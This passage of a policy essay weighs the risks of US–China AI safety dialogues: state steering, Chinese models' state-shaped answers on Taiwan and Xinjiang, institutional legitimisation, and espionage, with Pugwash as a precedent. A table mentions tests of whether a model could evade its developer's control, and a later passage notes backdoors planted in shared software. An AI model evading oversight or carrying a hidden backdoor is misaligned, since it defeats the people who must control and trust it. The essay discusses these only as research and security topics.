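Canada had 575 of the groups, or 14.38 per million residents, nearly five times the American rate of 2.89. Yu attributes the gap largely to deliberate targeting. But many of these groups serve Chinese communities, which make up a larger share of Canada's population. Recent censuses counted about 1.7 million people of Chinese origin in Canada and 5.5 million in the United States. Per person of Chinese origin, Canada has about twice as many linked groups as the United States, so there is a smaller gap for targeting to explain.

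The study defines a link broadly. In March 2026 Yu added a 576th Canadian group, an advocacy organisation co-founded by Senator Yuen Pau Woo, who had called the study disinformation. One of the group's founding directors had attended several forums run by China News Service, which the United Front Work Department oversees, and the study counts attendance as a link, according to The Bureau's *Canadian Senator's Advocacy Group Classified as Chinese Communist Party United Front-Linked* (2026). Woo objected that the method treats celebrating Chinese culture or promoting trade as conclusive evidence of co-optation.

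Woo has a point, although he didn't answer The Bureau's specific questions. The list shows whom the Party had reached by late 2023, when the data end, but not who was acting for it. Yu herself told The Bureau that building relationships with united front bodies isn't illegal.

A test that counts any link to the Party would be nearly useless for AI dialogues. Chinese universities have Party committees, and leading scientists often advise the government, so almost any Chinese delegation would have such links, whether the Party wanted to exploit the meeting or had barely noticed it. A more useful test is whether someone has steered the meeting, and how.

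### How a government could steer a dialogue

A government can choose who attends a dialogue, limit the agenda, push for certain wording in the joint text, control what its own public hears afterwards, and make foreigners careful about what they say. The archives of the Pugwash conferences contain examples of several of these tactics. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects work by historians who have used those archives, including Fabian Lüscher on the Soviet scientists and Paul Rubinson on the Americans. Historians don't yet have comparable records for AI dialogues, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

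Lüscher found that the Soviet Communist Party's top leadership approved the Soviet delegation to a 1955 meeting in London that helped lead to Pugwash. The delegation's head, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee and sometimes directly to Khrushchev. The closest parallel in AI is the Asia Society's dialogue, which the Chinese Communist Party's International Department co-hosts. The department presumably has a say in which Chinese guests attend. That would let the Party keep out people it finds inconvenient, but doesn't show that it has.

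Official approval can also be a reason to hold a meeting. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October 2026 that official AI talks matter partly because they show a "green light from the top in China". Experts without Beijing's approval might speak more freely, but their government would probably be less likely to listen to them.

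Control over the agenda is harder to detect. None of the five red lines that IDAIS participants proposed in Beijing would stop a government from using AI to censor or watch its own citizens. Chinese participants may have kept the subject out, or their Western colleagues may have avoided it because they expected it to be unwelcome. But the series exists to discuss catastrophic risks, and many of the Western scientists would have chosen much the same list on their own. Early drafts would help settle this, since a finished statement doesn't show what its signatories left out.

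Disputes over wording were common at Pugwash. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg recalled that at one conference the Soviet participants "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". After the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the organisers announced that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, called the outcome a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bentley Glass, a leading American participant, replied that the government had overestimated support for the plan at home. A text that suited Moscow could therefore also reflect what the American participants believed.

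The Brookings and Tsinghua teams largely avoided this problem in their glossary by printing each government's definitions side by side. IDAIS participants sign a common text, which attracts more attention but requires everyone to accept the same wording.

Publicity is the step with the best evidence from AI, though that evidence comes from coverage of essays rather than of meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four long Western essays on advanced AI. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. One translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, without the paragraph that singles out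 the CCP as a threat.

The researcher thinks individual editors probably made these cuts to stay out of trouble. Either way, readers learn that prominent Americans fear AI but not that some of them also fear the Chinese government's use of it. If editors cut a joint statement in the same way, a Western scientist who signs it can't control which of their views appear in China.

State media do report some disagreement, however. China Daily's article on the October event at Brookings said that James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, does not consider arms control a suitable framework for AI at this stage.

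Self-censorship by foreign participants is the hardest thing to document, because remarks that people decide not to make leave no record. An American who hopes to be invited back to Beijing has an obvious reason to avoid discussing Taiwan or Xinjiang. An anonymous survey of participants would be a reasonable way to start studying this.

The Pugwash papers contain an admission of this kind, though the pressure came from Washington. The physicist Bernard Feld, who led the American group, wrote after the 1965 conference in Venice that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would. He thought people in Washington were treating the conference as a test.

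### What "safe" AI means under Chinese rules

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, pledged to test their models for *anquan*. In the English version, they promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that such readings overlooked what Chinese regulators mean by *anquan*.

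Colville pointed to standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released in March 2025. They took effect that November and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Some of the 31 main risks they list match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. Sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standards helped write treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity" and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standards.

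Colville's team asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored projects. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". A few questions to three models can only illustrate the problem, but Zhipu's answers are relevant here because its head had signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing.

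If a dialogue called for every advanced model to pass a safety test before release, a Chinese developer could cite its 2,000-question test, and an American developer could cite its test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Both could claim to comply without changing anything, and neither would know whether the other's model was dangerous.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous. To many AI researchers it means that people can correct a system or switch it off, but a Chinese official can also use it to mean that the state controls what the system tells its users. A joint call for "safe and controllable" AI therefore doesn't commit its signatories to anything until they name the behaviour they want to prevent and the test they would accept. The Beijing red lines partly did this. One of them rules out helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and a company can't comply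 with that rule by censoring references to Taiwan.

None of this shows that Chinese concern about catastrophes is fake. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have tested models for self-replication and other dangers that worry Western scientists. A regulator can care about both weapons and political speech. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but people can use the same word without agreeing on its meaning.

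### Export controls and Western agendas

Beijing has often raised AI safety alongside its objections to American technology restrictions. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says AI should stay under human control and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese envoys complained about the restrictions again at the official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

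Xiao Qian's proposed pause in new restrictions before official talks would be a much smaller concession than lifting existing controls, but it could still be valuable to Beijing. If the governments met every three months and Washington held back new restrictions for a month before each meeting, it would add none for four months of the year.

The dialogues aren't always linked to export controls. China Daily's article on the Brookings event doesn't mention the controls, though the speakers may not have discussed them. Raising the controls isn't improper in itself. A government that believes its rival is trying to hold back its AI industry will naturally ask about this when the rival proposes limits on AI. The dialogue becomes a tool of trade policy if Chinese participants withhold cooperation on a shared danger, such as terrorists' use of AI, until Washington allows more chip sales to China.

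Western governments have also tried to use unofficial meetings. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views in that year's Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik. Two years later it learned that the State Department "discreetly" briefed American participants but sent no official representative, so that the department could more easily disown a conclusion it disliked. In the AI era, Americans briefed Pentagon officials before flying to the 2024 meeting in Thailand, and Beran's team at the White House used Track II meetings to test ideas about military talks.

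Supporters of the dialogues describe contacts like these as transfer. They would probably judge a Tsinghua professor more harshly for briefing the Foreign Ministry before flying to meet Americans, but the mechanism is the same. A dialogue that no government tries to use can't do much to change what governments do, so state involvement can't be the whole objection. It matters more whether the government wants something that would also make the other country safer, and whether the other participants know about its involvement.

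Funders can also set the agenda, much as a Chinese host might. A foundation worried about loss of control can pay for meetings on that subject and decline to fund meetings on surveillance or export controls, though participants who disliked that choice could look for another funder.

American companies have an even clearer interest, because a limit on training compute could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. It isn't surprising, then, that their appeal for a global slowdown was poorly received in China in September 2026. Amodei warns of catastrophe and is also one of the most vocal advocates of American controls on chip exports to China. These views are consistent if one thinks the Chinese government would misuse advanced AI, but a Chinese official could easily see the warning as an excuse for the controls.

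American scholars can publicly attack their government's China policy and usually keep their jobs, while a Chinese professor at a state university takes a much greater risk by criticising Beijing. Chinese participants still sometimes take positions that don't suit their government. Xiao criticised it for lacking a public agenda, and Chinese signatories in London took such a position on released weights. Neither position is dissent, but a government that controlled every word would have little reason to include them.

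### Whether listeners can allow for the Party's influence

One reply to the critics is that influence also runs towards China. The AI Frontiers study estimated that Chinese coverage of Amodei's essay had more than a million readers, and that coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the two countries race to build superintelligence, had about as many. About 85% of the pieces in the study summarised the essays neutrally. Most of the pieces came from technology and financial media, and there was little sign of a state campaign. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has described how Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers take up foreign debates about AI and feed them into regulation.

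The study's findings make it harder to argue that Chinese interest in AI risk is staged for foreigners. They are weaker evidence about the dialogues themselves, because the ideas spread through translations and social media without any meetings. Page views also don't show what officials believe. The idea for the study came from Oliver Guest, who already had an interest in such contacts as a co-author of IAPS's guide for organisers of AI dialogues. The findings are probably most useful to organisers, who can spend less time explaining basic risks and more on what to do about them.

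Supporters can also argue that listeners can discount what a participant says if they know whom the participant works for. Senator Bernie Sanders tested this on 29 April 2026 with a livestreamed panel of two scientists from North American universities and two from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) identified one of the panelists from China, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, as chair of the country's national expert committee on AI governance, and the other, Zeng Yi, as head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

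Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to partnering with the Chinese Communist Party in such discussions, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026). Bessent also criticised the event, five months before he announced the proposal for an AI incident line. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

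Knowing a speaker's affiliation helps only up to a point. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, the listener knows exactly how the speaker's interests differ but still can't learn everything the speaker knows. How much a viewer should discount each of the panel's claims therefore depends on the claim. Zeng cited a benchmark from his institute that covers 94 classes of AI safety threats, which other researchers can examine and try to reproduce. Xue partly blamed tension between the two countries for weak international governance. He may well be right, but his claim is harder to test and fits Beijing's preference for sharing the blame.

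### The Senate staff's case against Pugwash

American politicians made a similar charge against nuclear scientists during the Cold War. In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, published a staff analysis that portrayed the Pugwash conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and their American participants as dupes. It described the Communist scientists as captives of "an inflexible political dogma" and claimed that Western scientists had been unable to compete with them. The subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) covered Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament.

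Rubinson regards the 1961 analysis as a smear and notes that its sources were favourable articles in left-wing publications such as The Daily Worker. But the staff were partly right. Kraft and Sachse's volume documents that the Soviet Party controlled its delegation closely and that the Soviet press played down possible conflicts between Pugwash's positions and the Party's. Lüscher nevertheless rejects the idea that the Soviet scientists were merely promoting the Party's positions. He thinks they had at least two loyalties, to the Party and to an international community of scientists, and tried to satisfy both. In their reports to Moscow, they stressed whatever the conferences had in common with Soviet policy, which helped keep the contacts acceptable at home.

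The contacts were useful to at least one American official. Jerome Wiesner, who later became Kennedy's science adviser, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow and told the State Department afterwards that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. He later wrote that his relationships with Soviet scientists had been very important to his efforts to achieve the ban. The two governments agreed to a partial ban in 1963.

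Conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their government planned more tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The scientists may not have known about any such plan, but an American who took their assurances as a promise from their government would have been badly misled.

Feld thought these discussions were worth an occasional Soviet propaganda success. He underestimated how much those successes would hurt Pugwash in Washington. In 1964 the Johnson White House declined to send the Karlovy Vary conference a greeting, and a State Department official privately cited criticism of Pugwash in Congress. The department later considered cutting off funds. Weinberg had warned Feld not to dismiss its complaints, because he thought the conferences were most useful as a place to try out ideas that officials were discussing but had not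 yet adopted.

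## Whether engagement legitimises rival governments and surveillance institutions

President Johnson's staff declined to send a White House greeting to the 1964 Pugwash conference, perhaps because it would have lent the conference some of the president's standing. Critics of AI dialogues similarly say that a visit from famous foreign scientists legitimises a Chinese institution, meaning it raises the institution's standing with its own government, other states, funders or recruits. This can happen even if nobody in Beijing planned it.

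A laboratory that hosts a meeting on AI catastrophes may gain, and may deserve, a reputation for taking those dangers seriously. It may also come to seem respectable in general, so that a foreign university asks fewer questions before starting a joint project with it. Critics object mainly to this general respectability, because few of them would mind a Chinese laboratory becoming known for good safety research.

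### What is known about the Chinese hosts

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is the most awkward case for supporters of the dialogues. It co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in March 2024, and both its founding chairman and its chairman at the time took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. In the notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence.

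A listing is an official accusation that requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Officials need "reasonable cause" based on specific facts, and a committee from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote. The notice doesn't identify the models, the chips or any military customer, so outsiders can't use it to check the accusation.

BAAI objected that it was "a private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, though IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes it as government-backed. BAAI also said that its research was public and that it had been active in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (China Daily, 2025). Neither point rebuts the accusation, since an army can use published research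 and a laboratory can work on both safety and weapons. But BAAI was citing the dialogues as evidence of its good character, which is what critics expect institutions to do.

The evidence about other participants varies in kind:

- Zhipu AI, whose head signed the Beijing red lines, is also on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in January 2025.
- Tsinghua University provides many of the leading Chinese participants in IDAIS and the Brookings dialogue. The German think tank MERICS reports in *AI entanglements* that Tsinghua does important military AI research and trains computer science students from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). This is a documented tie rather than an official ruling.
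- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a body under the industry ministry, has joined Track II dialogues on the digital economy. It also describes itself as providing testing services in the military industry, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting together with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. MERICS describes the laboratory as state-backed, but state money alone doesn't tie a laboratory to the army or the police.

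### The study of joint research papers

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is easy to confuse with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), a separate institution that Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2018. "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", a report that the consultancy Strategy Risks published in December 2025, is about SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab, a research centre that the Zhejiang provincial government set up with a university and Alibaba.

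The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). About 3,000 of them, or 27%, had overseas co-authors, including researchers at MIT, Stanford and Oxford. According to the sponsor's summary, the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), SAIRI's papers acknowledge money from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once.

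Some of the ties it describes are specific. SAIRI's director came from China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that built the policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. The US Treasury has sanctioned the company. Zhejiang Lab partners with six PLA institutes.

The claim that joint papers helped to build surveillance tools is weaker. The Human Rights Foundation says a program called AlphaTracker can monitor people continuously in crowds, while NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour that can also recognise identities and track objects. Police could perhaps adapt such a program, but that doesn't show that they did.

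The study measures research collaboration, not dialogue. Researchers who write a paper together may develop a working method that a police contractor can use, which two days of discussion about red lines would not usually produce. Joint papers are also a poor measure of institutional approval. MERICS found nearly 37,000 AI papers with European and Chinese co-authors from 2017 to 2022, and most involved no formal partnership between institutions. About 44% had a Chinese co-author at an institution that the military controlled or had close ties to.

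Strategy Risks reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. It warned that continued silence might "normalize" partnerships with Chinese state-backed institutions. But one of the two was at Stanford, which had published with SAIRI, so collaboration doesn't always keep critics quiet. Properly testing whether it discourages criticism would require comparing centres at universities with and without Chinese partners, and checking whether the silent ones criticise any other government.

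SAIRI has also taken part in something more like a dialogue. SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports that SAIRI helped to organise a July 2025 forum on AI standards in Shanghai, which a United Nations Industrial Development Organization centre hosted for more than 200 experts. The UN's name may well have made SAIRI look more respectable to foreign engineers who knew nothing else about it.

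### Whether contact raised an institution's standing

For engagement to do harm by legitimising an institution, a meeting must raise that institution's standing. The institution must then use its higher standing to gain money, recruits, partners or gentler treatment, and use these to do harm it could not otherwise have done. There is some evidence that meetings raise standing, but very little for the later steps.

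In October 2024 IAPS named the five Chinese institutions that seemed most promising as counterparts for foreign governments' AI safety institutes. It included BAAI largely because of its international work, including its part in IDAIS and the safety sessions at its annual conference. Hosting dialogues had therefore improved BAAI's reputation with a Western think tank whose advice was meant partly for governments. Five months later the US government listed BAAI for military work. IAPS had assessed only BAAI's safety work, but a hurried reader could take the assessment as an endorsement of the whole institution.

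There is less evidence that the dialogue helped BAAI at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* reports that Premier Li Qiang visited BAAI on 13 March 2024, two days after the IDAIS meeting ended, but that he also went to the technology company Baidu that day and talked about AI's importance to economic development. Officials were touring AI laboratories around the annual session of the national legislature, so the premier would probably have visited anyway.

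Chinese politicians value the company of famous scientists. In July 2025 Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, received Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of the two men and reports Chen's remark that AI was a strategic priority for the city. The visit gave Hinton access to a senior politician and Shanghai some prestige that had little to do with AI safety.

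The best evidence that foreign contact strengthens Chinese institutions concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They concluded that including Chinese experts in the Bletchley summit, and in a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, had "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" in China, though one ranked below economic growth. They expected CnAISDA's launch to give its members more influence.

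CnAISDA seems to have been designed with foreigners in mind. It debuted in Paris, and when Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, its website was only in English and it showed no sign of having its own staff or budget. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions.

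A critic could fairly conclude that foreign engagement rewarded China for creating CnAISDA, a body that looks like a safety institute but doesn't test models. CnAISDA's standing also extends to members such as BAAI and CCID, whatever else they do. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful and regard CnAISDA as a victory for people who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and were still a minority in Chinese AI policy. Both conclusions could be right, since the launch can help scientists worried about those risks as well as a ministry that wants good publicity.

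Taking part in the dialogues didn't protect institutions from Washington, which listed Zhipu ten months after the company's head signed the red lines, and BAAI a year after it hosted the meeting that produced them. Surveillance laboratories also don't need the dialogues to get money. Zhejiang Lab hosted none of the IDAIS meetings, yet the provincial government gave it $1.25 billion between 2021 and 2023. Nobody appears to have shown that an AI safety dialogue led to more surveillance or a stronger military, and a few meetings a year would have little influence compared with state budgets of that size.

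### Who has to be in the room

Defenders of these dialogues usually reply to critics that the people who build dangerous systems have to be in the discussion. This is a strong argument for including Chinese AI developers and the scientists who advise them, but it doesn't justify every partner. CCID, for example, has little connection to AI, and a meeting on catastrophic risks would probably lose nothing without it.

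Supporters also argue that a boycott would hurt the wrong people. CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Chinese officials listen to him partly because he is recognised abroad, and without that recognition, those who care only about growth would find him easier to ignore.

Organisers can keep much of this benefit without giving a doubtful institution the status of host. IDAIS held its 2024 Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, and Chinese scientists attended. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams also meet in neutral countries. But the participants in Beijing met senior Chinese officials on the second day, which would have been much harder to arrange in Italy. Organisers therefore have to weigh such access against the status they give the host. For joint research, MERICS sensibly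 suggests examining both the partner institution and the particular work, and managing the risks rather than cutting ties.

### The dispute over Bletchley Park

The British government faced a similar choice in 2023, when it invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Because the summit was official, the invitation recognised the Chinese government more directly than a scientists' meeting would have. The timing was poor, because the arrest of an alleged spy in Parliament had just become public. Downing Street insisted that Britain "must be in the room" with China, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*.

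Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. She objected that Beijing used AI for oppression and that "no reasonable person" expected it to keep any agreement made there (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Sunak replied that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Some Conservative critics of Beijing agreed with him. Bob Seely thought the invitation was broadly good news, although he saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

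Sunak compromised by inviting Chinese officials to the first day of the summit and reserving the second for like-minded countries. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm.

Truss's prediction about broken promises is hard to test because the declaration required so little of its signatories. Her objection about oppression is stronger, since the summit's purpose did not require China to change how it used AI against its own citizens. But Singer and colleagues' findings suggest that the invitation also did some good by making AI safety a more acceptable subject in Chinese politics.

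### China's version of the worry

Chinese officials can also ask what they endorse by attending. Days before the summit, China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be keeping open the option of withdrawing, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Biden administration had just tightened controls on AI chip sales to China, and the next day Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes such restrictions. By attending, China risked appearing to approve rules written by countries that were trying to slow its AI industry. It was also excluded from the summit's second day, which probably made attending harder to justify.

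A year later, safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of their international network without China, as MERICS notes. The listing of BAAI then gave Chinese scientists another reason for suspicion. The United States had sanctioned an institute that had hosted Americans and called for limits on dangerous AI, and anyone in Beijing who had opposed the meeting with them could say that cooperation had brought the institute no benefit. Military work may still have justified the listing, in which case hosting a dialogue was no reason for Washington to hold back.

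Attendance has not obviously made China more deferential. When Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced CnAISDA in 2025, she publicly challenged Bengio's warnings about freely downloadable models, an area where Chinese companies are strong.

Beijing has also built up its own venues. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech and China promoted an alternative model for global AI development and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, as specialists discuss in DigiChina's *Forum*. Western scientists who go to Shanghai now have to consider whether they are endorsing a Chinese-led order, much as Chinese officials had to consider what they would endorse at Bletchley.

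## Espionage and the leakage of sensitive information

A Western scientist who attends a meeting in Shanghai may give away information as well as prestige. This could happen in four ways:

- participants teach each other something that helps to build more dangerous AI
- they reveal how capable their own side's systems are
- an intelligence service recruits one of them
- someone copies files or passwords from a phone or laptop that a participant brought along.

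Organisers can choose topics carefully to reduce the risk that honest participants teach or reveal too much by accident, but this does little to stop recruitment or theft, which are deliberate.

### Which topics are safe to discuss

In a May 2024 IAPS brief on Track II topics, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams cover leaks that come from the agenda itself, but not espionage. They call the spread of dangerous know-how "proliferation" and the accidental exposure of a country's abilities "unintended capabilities disclosure".

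Proliferation is a problem even at a meeting about safety, because many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. This makes the model less likely to misbehave but also better at following instructions, including an army's. Disclosing a system's weaknesses does a different kind of harm, because a rival that learns that the AI running a power grid is easy to fool knows where to attack.

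Guest and Williams consider a topic to have a low risk of proliferation if people can discuss it without unpublished technical details, and a low risk of disclosure if they can discuss it without unpublished information about what systems can do. For measures to keep AI away from terrorists or other countries, they also require that knowing how a measure works doesn't make it easier to defeat. The table gives some of their examples.

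| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Whether outsiders should audit models before release | How one company audits its models | The details may expose a model's design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether to have one national regulator or several | Which dangers regulators should tackle first | The answer may draw on tests of unreleased models |
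| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold a dangerous result | How companies protect model weights | A thief could use the details |
| Safety research | How to detect unusual behaviour by an AI system | How to improve human feedback during training | Better feedback also makes models more capable |
| Testing | Whether a model could evade its developer's control | Whether a model could help build a weapon | Testers coax out the ability they are testing for, and a rival could copy the technique |

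Participants can also reveal things without stating them. If people from one company keep returning to cyberattacks, listeners may conclude that the company has a model that is good at them. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of this, and that the company's staff would raise the subject 80% of the time if they had such a model and 40% of the time if they didn't. Hearing them raise it should then increase the listener's estimate to 46%. Organisers can prevent much of this by putting cyberattacks on the agenda for everyone, so that it no longer matters who brings them up.

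Disclosure can sometimes reduce risk, because a government that overestimates its rival may race harder than it needs to and might slow down if it had accurate information. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races. In one, more information makes the race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Guest and Williams sensibly base their case for caution on national security rather than on these models.

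Keeping to public information prevents scientists from describing new dangers they have seen in unreleased models, which may be the most useful contribution they could make. Hypothetical scenarios are one way around this, because they let people discuss a failure without saying whether it has happened in their own laboratory. At the thirteenth round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, participants worked through cases involving non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

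### Research with a rival

Joint research exposes more than conversation does, since the partners may need access to each other's code, tests or computers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do damage.

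Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. Verification methods usually confirm a claim a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used for a training run, and confirming that number doesn't help anyone build a better model. But an inspector could learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner could hide a flaw in the method that would let it cheat later. They suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

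Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Governments and companies sometimes skew international standards in their own favor, but this doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder to do safely. A computing cluster for safety research can also train dangerous models, and a partner could plant a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software. Evaluations can reveal techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for instance, that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests for false or biased content are much less sensitive than tests of hacking ability.

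Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, but few AI safety methods can be separated so neatly from the systems they protect.

The ranking reflects considered judgement rather than measurement, and two of the co-authors, Siddiqui and Bengio, have a stake in cooperation through IDAIS. It also concerns research on verification, which is much easier to agree on than verification itself. American and Chinese scientists could safely design a method for counting chips even if both governments refused to let anyone use it.

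### Recruitment through think tanks

Court records show how an intelligence service can use a think tank's name. *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017) sets out the FBI's evidence against Kevin Mallory, a former US official who had held a Top Secret clearance. In February 2017, a recruiter contacted Mallory on a social media site and introduced him to a man who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, one of the city's largest think tanks.

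Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April. By his own account, his contacts there paid him $25,000, asked him for papers on US policy and gave him a device for sending secret messages. They also encouraged him to look for a government job. He told the FBI that he had given them only two short, unclassified papers. Investigators then found three classified documents on the device, one of them Top Secret, and messages in which he discussed payment. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

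According to the FBI, the Shanghai branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, uses the academy's staff to spot and assess possible sources. The branch's officers have also posed as academy employees. The academy's name was useful because a visitor who checked its reputation would have found a respected institution.

In another case, Jun Wei Yeo, a doctoral student from Singapore, gave a presentation in Beijing in 2015, and people who claimed to work for Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. The US Justice Department says he later used a professional networking site to find Americans with access to sensitive information and paid some of them to write reports. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament about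 similar approaches on LinkedIn, and the British government named think-tank staff among the targets.

Neither Mallory nor Yeo was recruited at an AI safety dialogue. IAPS's brief and the study by Bucknall and colleagues describe how information could leak through cooperation on AI safety, but neither cites a dialogue where this happened. That is only mildly reassuring, because successful recruitment stays secret. The FBI found Mallory's messages on a device he had handed over himself.

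A dialogue could help a recruiter. It brings retired generals and former officials together with foreign counterparts, shows who knows what, and gives the recruiter a natural excuse to email later and offer a fee for a short paper. But Mallory's recruiter found him online, without any meeting. A dialogue therefore probably helps recruiters approach targets more often than it helps them find people they would otherwise have missed.

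### Institutes with ties to Chinese intelligence

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the best-known think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). CCAS, an Indian research centre, describes CICIR as a bureau of the ministry, and the US government's Open Source Center called it "MSS-affiliated" in a 2011 profile. CICIR is also a serious research body, and the newsletter AI Safety in China calls it one of the country's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks.

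CICIR has taken part in unofficial dialogues with Americans for years, including one on cybersecurity that it began in 2009 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In January 2026, CICIR and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences attended a forum on AI and security that Tsinghua CISS held, according to Fudan University (2026), which lists only Chinese institutions. In July, CICIR, the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research attended a seminar on military AI at Tsinghua, according to CISS (2026).

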